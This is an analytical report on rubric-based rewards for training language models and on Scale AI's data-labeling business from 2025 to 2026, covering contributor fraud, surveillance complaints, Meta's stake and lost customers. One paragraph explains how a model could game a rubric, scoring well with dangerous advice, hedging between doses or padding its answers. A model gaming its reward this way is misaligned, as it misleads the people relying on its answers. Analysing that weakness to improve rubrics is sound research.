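A preference comparison tells the reward model which answer an expert liked but not why. A rubric states the reasons, and a language model can then apply them to any number of new answers. Gunjal and colleagues define the score of answer $\hat{y}$ to prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. Take a rubric with criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points. An answer that meets the first and third scores (5 + 2)/(5 + 3 + 2), or 0.7. With one criterion, "the final answer is correct", the formula reduces to the verifiable rewards used for mathematics and code.

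For their main experiments, the researchers built two sets of about 20,000 questions each, one in medicine and one in science, with an average of 7.5 grading criteria per question. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, rather than experts, generated these rubrics from reference answers already in public datasets. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, graded them. Reinforcement learning then made the answers that scored above the average for that question more likely.

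Results were better when the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single grade from 1 to 10 than when the weighted sum was used. Compared with a judge that had no rubric, single grading improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria from physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. Both are relative gains, so a rise from 20 to 22 points would count as 10%.

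The team also used HealthBench to compare human-written rubrics with machine-generated ones. They trained on 3,500 of its prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's grade, with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
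| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics from physicians did no better than rubrics that a model derived from a good reference answer. Without that answer, the model's rubrics scored almost 4 points lower and barely beat a judge that was given the reference answer. (The paper says that even its weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" that judge, but the gap is 0.3 points.) This is a mixed result for a company that sells expert labor. Expert knowledge clearly helped, but a lab might get most of the benefit by paying for one good reference answer and having a model write the rubric.

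Some details of the rubrics made little difference. In a separate test, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about common mistakes left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the machine-written criteria about mistakes were poor, because predicting how a model will go wrong takes human experience of the field.

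GPT-4o mini graded the answers in both training and the HealthBench tests, so some of the improvement could come from learning to suit that particular grader. OpenAI had the same worry about Scale's annotators in 2019. The GPQA gain is more reassuring because that test has an answer key.

A model can also exploit the rubric. In the bicarbonate example, suppose an answer applies the right formula and uses the patient's details correctly, but recommends giving the full 780 at once. The paper's experiments gave an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and avoiding a mistake 0.9. With those weights, the answer meets criteria worth 1.7 out of 5.3, so it scores 0.32 despite its dangerous advice. It might score higher if it mentioned both doses and left the reader to choose. A false statement doesn't lower the score if no criterion covers it, and a long answer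 that touches on every likely item may outscore a short, correct one. Experts can reduce the problem by reading high-scoring answers and adding criteria for the tricks they find, which is one reason rubric work tends to continue after the first version.

Rubrics can also help where a program can already check the result. The 2026 survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* notes that checking the final answer ignores how the model reached it. It cites work in which rubrics penalize false reasoning steps that such a check would miss, and other work in which combining rubric rewards with rewards from answer checks did better than using either alone.

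### Spam, weak vetting and open files

Expert data depends on contributors having the expertise they claim. In June 2025 the business magazine Inc. reported on internal Scale documents from 2023 and 2024 about its work for Google's chatbot, then called Bard and later Gemini. One program was meant for people with relevant degrees. The documents describe a struggle with what Scale called spam, including gibberish, wrong information and text that contributors had generated with ChatGPT. Former contractors described lax vetting. Scale replied that the article contained many inaccuracies, and that its safeguards detected and removed spam before anything reached a customer. The documents support part of that reply, since they show that Scale detected at least some spam, but they cannot show how much it missed.

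People could also get past the vetting by using the account of someone who had already proved their qualifications. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes online groups where people tried to buy and sell accounts for data work, including one post that showed an Outlier dashboard.

Later that month Business Insider found that Scale had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters read thousands of pages in 85 documents. At least seven were manuals, marked confidential by Google, that described Bard's weaknesses, such as trouble with complex questions, and how contractors should correct them. Meta's files linked to recordings of good and bad speech prompts. For xAI, a project named Xylophone used 700 prompts to improve conversation on subjects from plumbing to a zombie apocalypse.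 Other files listed contractors' private email addresses and named people whom Scale suspected of cheating. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from its systems.

The files show that labs wanted physicists and programmers but were still paying for ordinary conversation and for judgments of how a voice sounded. Even contributors Scale hired as specialists did not always do specialist work. Down (2026) reported in the Guardian article *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* that Outlier had recruited experts in fields such as medicine, physics and economics, and that workers on the platform described collecting other people's personal data from social media. They said this was far from the work they had expected, refining advanced models.

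### Monitoring of contributors in Europe

Scale's efforts to stop fraud also led to a dispute. On October 15, 2026, DiPLab, a research group that studies platform labor, and Reversing.Works, a collective that analyzes software on behalf of workers, published *Surveillance at scale*, a report on Outlier in Europe. They interviewed 35 contributors and examined the platform's software. According to Carrer, those interviewed earned about 1,200 euros a month on average, 30% below the cost of living. Outlier released tasks in batches to many people at once, gave the work to whoever clicked first, and did not pay for time spent waiting. Tasks usually had a limit of around 20 minutes, which rewarded speed over care because, contributors said, running over halved their pay.

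The researchers also identified 16 tracking programs and concluded that these sent contributors' data to other companies without valid consent. Thirty-five interviews can show that such conditions exist but not how common they are. The groups also have a stake in the outcome, because they helped the privacy organization noyb prepare five legal complaints against Scale in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000. Two years earlier, Zhu had said that tens of thousands of people were being paid, so noyb's figure may include many who registered and did little or no work.

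Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) summarizes a Reuters report on the complaints, which describe up to 19 trackers, some of which recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that the data could be used to reconstruct a video of a work session. The complaints also object to repeated face scans and allege that Scale did not answer people who asked for their own data.

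Scale rejected the allegations. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), the company said that identity checks and monitoring prevent fraud, protect customers' secrets and ensure accurate pay. It also said that contributors agree to its practices and turn on the screen-recording tool themselves, and that it neither sells their personal data nor uses it to train customers' models. However, Outlier's August 2026 notice on screen monitoring gives a legitimate business interest, not consent, as Scale's legal basis for the tool under European privacy law. The tool captures the screen about once a minute. Contributors who refuse it can stay on Outlier but cannot do paid work on projects that require it. No regulator had ruled on the case when Rijo (2026) described it on October 28 in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*.

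## The Meta stake and the loss of customers, June 2025 to December 2026

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit working on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence). Wang became Meta's chief AI officer and took about ten Scale employees with him, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer and a former Uber executive, became interim chief executive.

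*OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) puts the price of Meta's 49% stake at $14.3 billion. Some reports give $14.8 billion. Weinberg, a reporter at The Information, got that figure from two unnamed people before the deal was final, and CRN's *Scale AI Layoffs Hit 14 Percent Of Staff After Meta's $14.8B Investment* still used it a month later. The lower price agrees better with the $29 billion valuation in most reports, since it implies a total of $29.2 billion, while $14.8 billion implies $30.2 billion. At either price, Scale's valuation had more than doubled in 13 months.

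Weinberg's sources said the cash would go to Scale's existing shareholders, who would also keep their shares. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* adds that the deal provided some funding for growth and that Meta's shares carry no votes. Meta still has some influence through Scale's board. When Scale AI (2026) announced a new chief executive in July 2026, it identified Wang, still Meta's chief AI officer, as chairman.

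### Why Meta's rivals objected

A lab that orders training data has to show the supplier what it is working on. Its prompts reveal which skills it wants to improve. The answers that annotators compare often come from an unreleased model, so they reveal how good it is and where it fails. The instructions explain what the lab considers a better answer. Google's manuals for Scale's contractors, for example, had described the weaknesses of its chatbot Bard. A competitor who saw this material could learn how a lab's next model would improve, months before its release.

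Within days of the deal, Reuters reported that labs competing with Meta feared exposing their research priorities and plans, citing five unnamed sources (*Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal*, carried by Ada Derana, 2025). Customers often gave Scale confidential data and prototype products to work with. The sources did not allege that Meta had already seen a rival's files.

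Scale answered that it protected its customers' data. Tech Edition's *Meta's investment doesn't change Scale AI's priorities, says new CEO* (2025) quotes Droege as saying of Meta in a July 2 interview, "There's no preferential access that they have to anything." *Meta Befriends Scale AI* had described the deal as giving Meta priority access to Scale's data operations. The two statements may concern different kinds of access, both of which a rival lab had reason to dislike: getting annotators before other customers do, and seeing those customers' projects.

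Scale later made a similar argument about Chinese labs. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, a post on the company's blog, Fenkell (2026) writes that Scale refuses to sell them data because training data carries "the priorities of the labs that commissioned it" and shows where American AI is heading. If so, Google had grounds to worry about a supplier that Meta half owned, whatever promises came with the deal.

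### The money at stake

Scale's revenue in 2024 was about $870 million. Scale gave this figure to Forbes, and The Information found it in documents shown to investors. It was about 15% below the company's target of more than $1 billion.

The figures for individual customers are less certain. Reuters' unnamed sources said that Google, Scale's largest customer, had paid about $150 million in 2024, or 17% of Scale's revenue. One of them said Google had planned to pay about $200 million in 2025. Neither company confirmed these amounts. According to the same report, OpenAI spent far less than Google. The report gives no amounts for Microsoft or xAI.

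Even if Google's share was only 17%, losing it would have hurt Scale. Reuters' sources said Scale earned most of its money from generative AI developers, a small group of companies that could all object to Meta's stake for the same reason. The sources expected carmakers and the US government, which also bought labeled data from Scale, to stay.

The deal also came when Scale expected rapid growth. *Scale AI Expects to More Than Double Sales to $2 Billion* (Bloomberg Law, April 2025) cites an unnamed person who said the company expected $2 billion in revenue for 2025. Google's planned spending would have been a tenth of that.

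### How the customers responded

Five sources told Reuters that Google planned to cut ties with Scale. Google talked with several of Scale's competitors in the week of the deal and wanted to move all its key contracts. Two sources said the structure of such contracts would let it leave quickly. Three sources said Google had been looking for additional suppliers for more than a year, so the deal sped up a change already underway. Google declined to comment, and Scale would not discuss it. In July CRN cited a Business Insider report that Google and other large clients had halted projects with Scale. Google has not said publicly how much of its work it moved.

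The evidence on Microsoft and xAI is weaker. Reuters reported that Microsoft was backing away from Scale, and one source said xAI was looking to leave. Microsoft declined to comment and xAI did not respond. These reports describe the companies' intentions in June 2025 and don't establish whether either stopped working with Scale.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz of Bloomberg that the company was phasing out its work with Scale and had started before the deal. Over the previous six to 12 months, the spokesperson said, OpenAI had concluded that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. It wanted more specialized data for developing models that reason through problems and agents that carry out tasks with little supervision. The spokesperson also said that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data.

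A week earlier, however, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had indicated that OpenAI would remain a customer, Metz reports. Speaking at a conference in Paris just after the deal, she said she expected more acquisitions in the industry and did not want OpenAI to "ice the ecosystem" because of them. Reuters reported that she described Scale as one of OpenAI's many data suppliers.

The two accounts can both be true if OpenAI was reducing its orders gradually and Friar meant the work that remained. Reuters' sources had said that OpenAI decided to pull back several months before the deal, and Forbes had also reported a long wind-down. Those reports support the spokesperson's timing more than the stated reason, because a company leaving a supplier may prefer to cite its own needs rather than its fear of a competitor. TBPN Digest (2025), which summarizes a technology talk show, says that OpenAI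 left because of the conflict of interest with Meta, though both motives may have played a part.

OpenAI complained about expertise even though Scale had spent the previous year recruiting specialists. OpenAI had apparently decided that other suppliers were better at recruiting them. An unnamed person told Metz that OpenAI had come to rely more on companies such as Mercor, which began by using AI to recruit technology workers and now finds experts to train models.

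### Where the work went

Surge AI, Scale's largest competitor, had overtaken it in revenue before Meta bought its stake in Scale. According to TBPN Digest, Surge took in more than $1 billion in 2024, against Scale's $870 million, with 110 employees and no outside investment. Edwin Chen founded Surge in 2020 after seeing poor data labeling at Facebook. Surge charged two to five times as much as Scale, so its higher revenue does not mean that it delivered more data. Labs were apparently willing to pay much more for data they considered better.

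Mercor grew fastest in the months around the deal. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that its annualized revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million in September (annualized revenue projects a recent period's sales over a full year). That increase is larger than the total Google had reportedly planned to spend with Scale in 2025. SiliconANGLE suggests that customers leaving Scale may explain part of the growth, but labs were also buying more expert data overall, and nobody has published a breakdown. A July 2026 headline in The Information describes Mercor's growth as reliant on the biggest AI companies, which would leave Mercor exposed to the kind of customer loss Scale suffered.

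These revenue figures include money that the suppliers pass on to annotators. Mercor counts everything its customers pay as revenue, then gives a significant part of it to its experts. Surge and Scale do the same, according to a statement reported in TechCrunch's *Sources*. If so, the companies' revenues are comparable but indicate little about their profits.

Other competitors told Reuters they benefited at once. Garrett Lord, the head of Handshake, which supplies people with doctorates and other experts, said demand had "tripled overnight". Manu Sharma of Labelbox predicted that customers leaving Scale would probably bring his company hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. Jonathan Siddharth of Turing said labs now considered a neutral supplier essential. All three companies were selling to the customers they described.

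Scale also accused Mercor of competing unfairly. According to TechCrunch, Scale alleged in a lawsuit that a former employee who moved to Mercor had stolen more than 100 confidential documents, including material on Scale's customer strategies. The allegation is not evidence that any customer left Scale because of the alleged theft.

### What the departures reveal about dependence

Reports suggest that the labs could leave Scale fairly easily, which would be unlikely if they had depended heavily on it. Google was able to open talks with several replacements in a single week, and its contracts reportedly allowed a quick move. OpenAI had reduced its orders over six to 12 months while continuing to develop new kinds of models. Other companies could recruit experts from the same pool of freelancers.

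Harm to the models is much harder to assess. Neither Reuters nor Metz reports that any lab's models got worse, but both stories appeared within about a week of the deal, before a change of supplier could have affected a finished model. A lab whose models did get worse would also have little reason to announce it.

Google and OpenAI kept releasing new models after losing some or all of Scale's work, but that does not show the work was unimportant. Both labs already used several suppliers, so they could order more from the others. They also had years of data, and hard problems with reliable solutions stay useful longer than comparisons of old models' answers. Labs could also do more of the work themselves. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Reuters that many labs wanted to hire their own annotators to keep their data secure.

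Measuring Scale's contribution would require training the same model with and without its data, and no lab has published such a test. The customers' departures suggest that labs could replace Scale as a supplier but still needed the kind of work it sold. They are weaker evidence about the data.

### Meta's own use of Scale

Meta remained a customer after it became an owner, but did not rely on Scale alone. In August 2025 TechCrunch reported, citing unnamed sources, that researchers in Wang's new lab considered Scale's data low quality and preferred Surge and Mercor. Meta disputed that there was a quality problem. The report is hard to check from outside, though it resembles OpenAI's stated reason for leaving. Concern about Meta's ownership also would not explain why Meta's own researchers would prefer other suppliers.

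By 2026 Meta was also using its own staff to label data. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta had assigned skilled engineers in a 6,500-person unit to this work. Some employees called the unit "the gulag", and one took over a livestream open to thousands of staff to insult an executive. Meta later paused a separate program that collected training data from its employees' work, after objections over privacy, according to *'Watching Really Smart People'* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

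Engineers are expensive annotators, so Meta presumably wanted something from them that it could not easily buy. They know how a large company's software is built, and Meta can show them confidential code without sending it to a supplier. The assignment may therefore reflect the type of data Meta needed more than any failure by Scale, but it shows that Meta still needed in-house work while owning nearly half of a data company.

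### Scale's layoffs and its revenue

In July 2025, a month after the deal, Scale laid off about 200 of its 1,400 full-time employees (14%) and stopped working with about 500 contractors. Droege told staff in an email quoted by CRN that he was restructuring the generative AI division to focus on its "biggest and most profitable opportunities". Scale said it would also hire hundreds of people to serve companies and governments.

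Droege was moving Scale toward what it calls its applications business, which builds AI systems for customers such as Ernst & Young, Cisco and the US military. According to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025), he said in September 2025 that this business brought in $200 million to $300 million and that the older data business was "very, very large". He also said that Scale had grown every month since the deal. In a review of 2025, Scale AI (2026) reported that the data business had grown strongly, done best in the second half and become profitable.

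Those statements can be true only if other sales more than made up for the loss of Google's work, or if Google kept more of its work with Scale than its reported plans suggested. Scale mentions one source of new data sales, robotics and similar uses, for which it delivered more than 150,000 hours of data. It also added ten robotics customers. Scale does not report how much frontier labs spent, so strong growth in its data business overall does not show that the labs came back.

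Published figures for Scale's 2025 revenue differ by a factor of two. Scale told Forbes that it took in just under $1 billion, which is less than 15% above 2024. Latka's *Scale AI revenue, valuation & funding* lists $2 billion and cites Wikipedia. That figure probably comes from the April 2025 forecast, which predates the deal and gives the same number. It also conflicts with Forbes's figure of $2.5 billion for Scale's revenue over its entire history, because $870 million in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025 would add up to more than that.

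Two other figures near $1 billion measure different things. Scale's review attributes its record year to "over $1B in new business", which appears to mean contracts signed, not revenue received. *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* (Heath, 2026) reports that Scale reached an annual run rate of $1 billion, which projects a full year's revenue from a shorter period. The best estimate of 2025 revenue is therefore Scale's own figure of just under $1 billion, about half of what it had reportedly expected before the deal. It is unclear how much of the shortfall came from departing customers, since Scale had also missed its target in 2024.

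There is no final revenue figure for 2026. In a post marking Scale's tenth anniversary, Wang wrote that the company was generating more than $1 billion in revenue, according to Traders Union's *Alexandr Wang*, which does not specify the period. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scale was aiming for more than $1 billion for the year.

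### A new chief executive and the December 2026 layoffs

Francis deSouza, previously chief operating officer of Google Cloud, became Scale's chief executive on August 10, 2026. According to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026), Scale expected its applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months, or by about January 2028. DeSouza presented applications as an addition to data labeling, and he expected demand for labeling to grow too.

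The forecast could come true without a collapse in data sales. If applications brought in $200 million to $300 million of the nearly $1 billion in 2025, data brought in roughly $700 million to $800 million. Scale expected applications revenue to double in 2026. If it doubled again in 2027, it would reach $800 million to $1.2 billion, enough to match or pass data revenue that had stayed flat at its 2025 level.

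On December 3, 2026, Business Insider reported that Scale was laying off employees in its frontier data team, which helps AI labs refine and evaluate their models. Scale confirmed the cuts without giving a number, and a person familiar with them said they affected dozens of people. Joe Osborne, a spokesperson, said Scale was still investing in this business and restructuring the team to suit the changing needs of labs and other customers. The company had about 1,300 full-time employees in mid-2026, slightly fewer than before the 2025 layoffs.

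Faisal names OpenAI and Google among the labs the team serves. But OpenAI had announced its departure 18 months earlier, and Google had reportedly planned to leave. Both may have kept or resumed some projects, or the article may repeat an old list of customers. In its July announcement, Scale claimed "many of the major frontier labs" as customers but did not name them. That December, Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) gave a short list of Scale's clients that included Ernst & Young, the Mayo Clinic and the US Department of Defense. Meta was the only frontier lab on the list.
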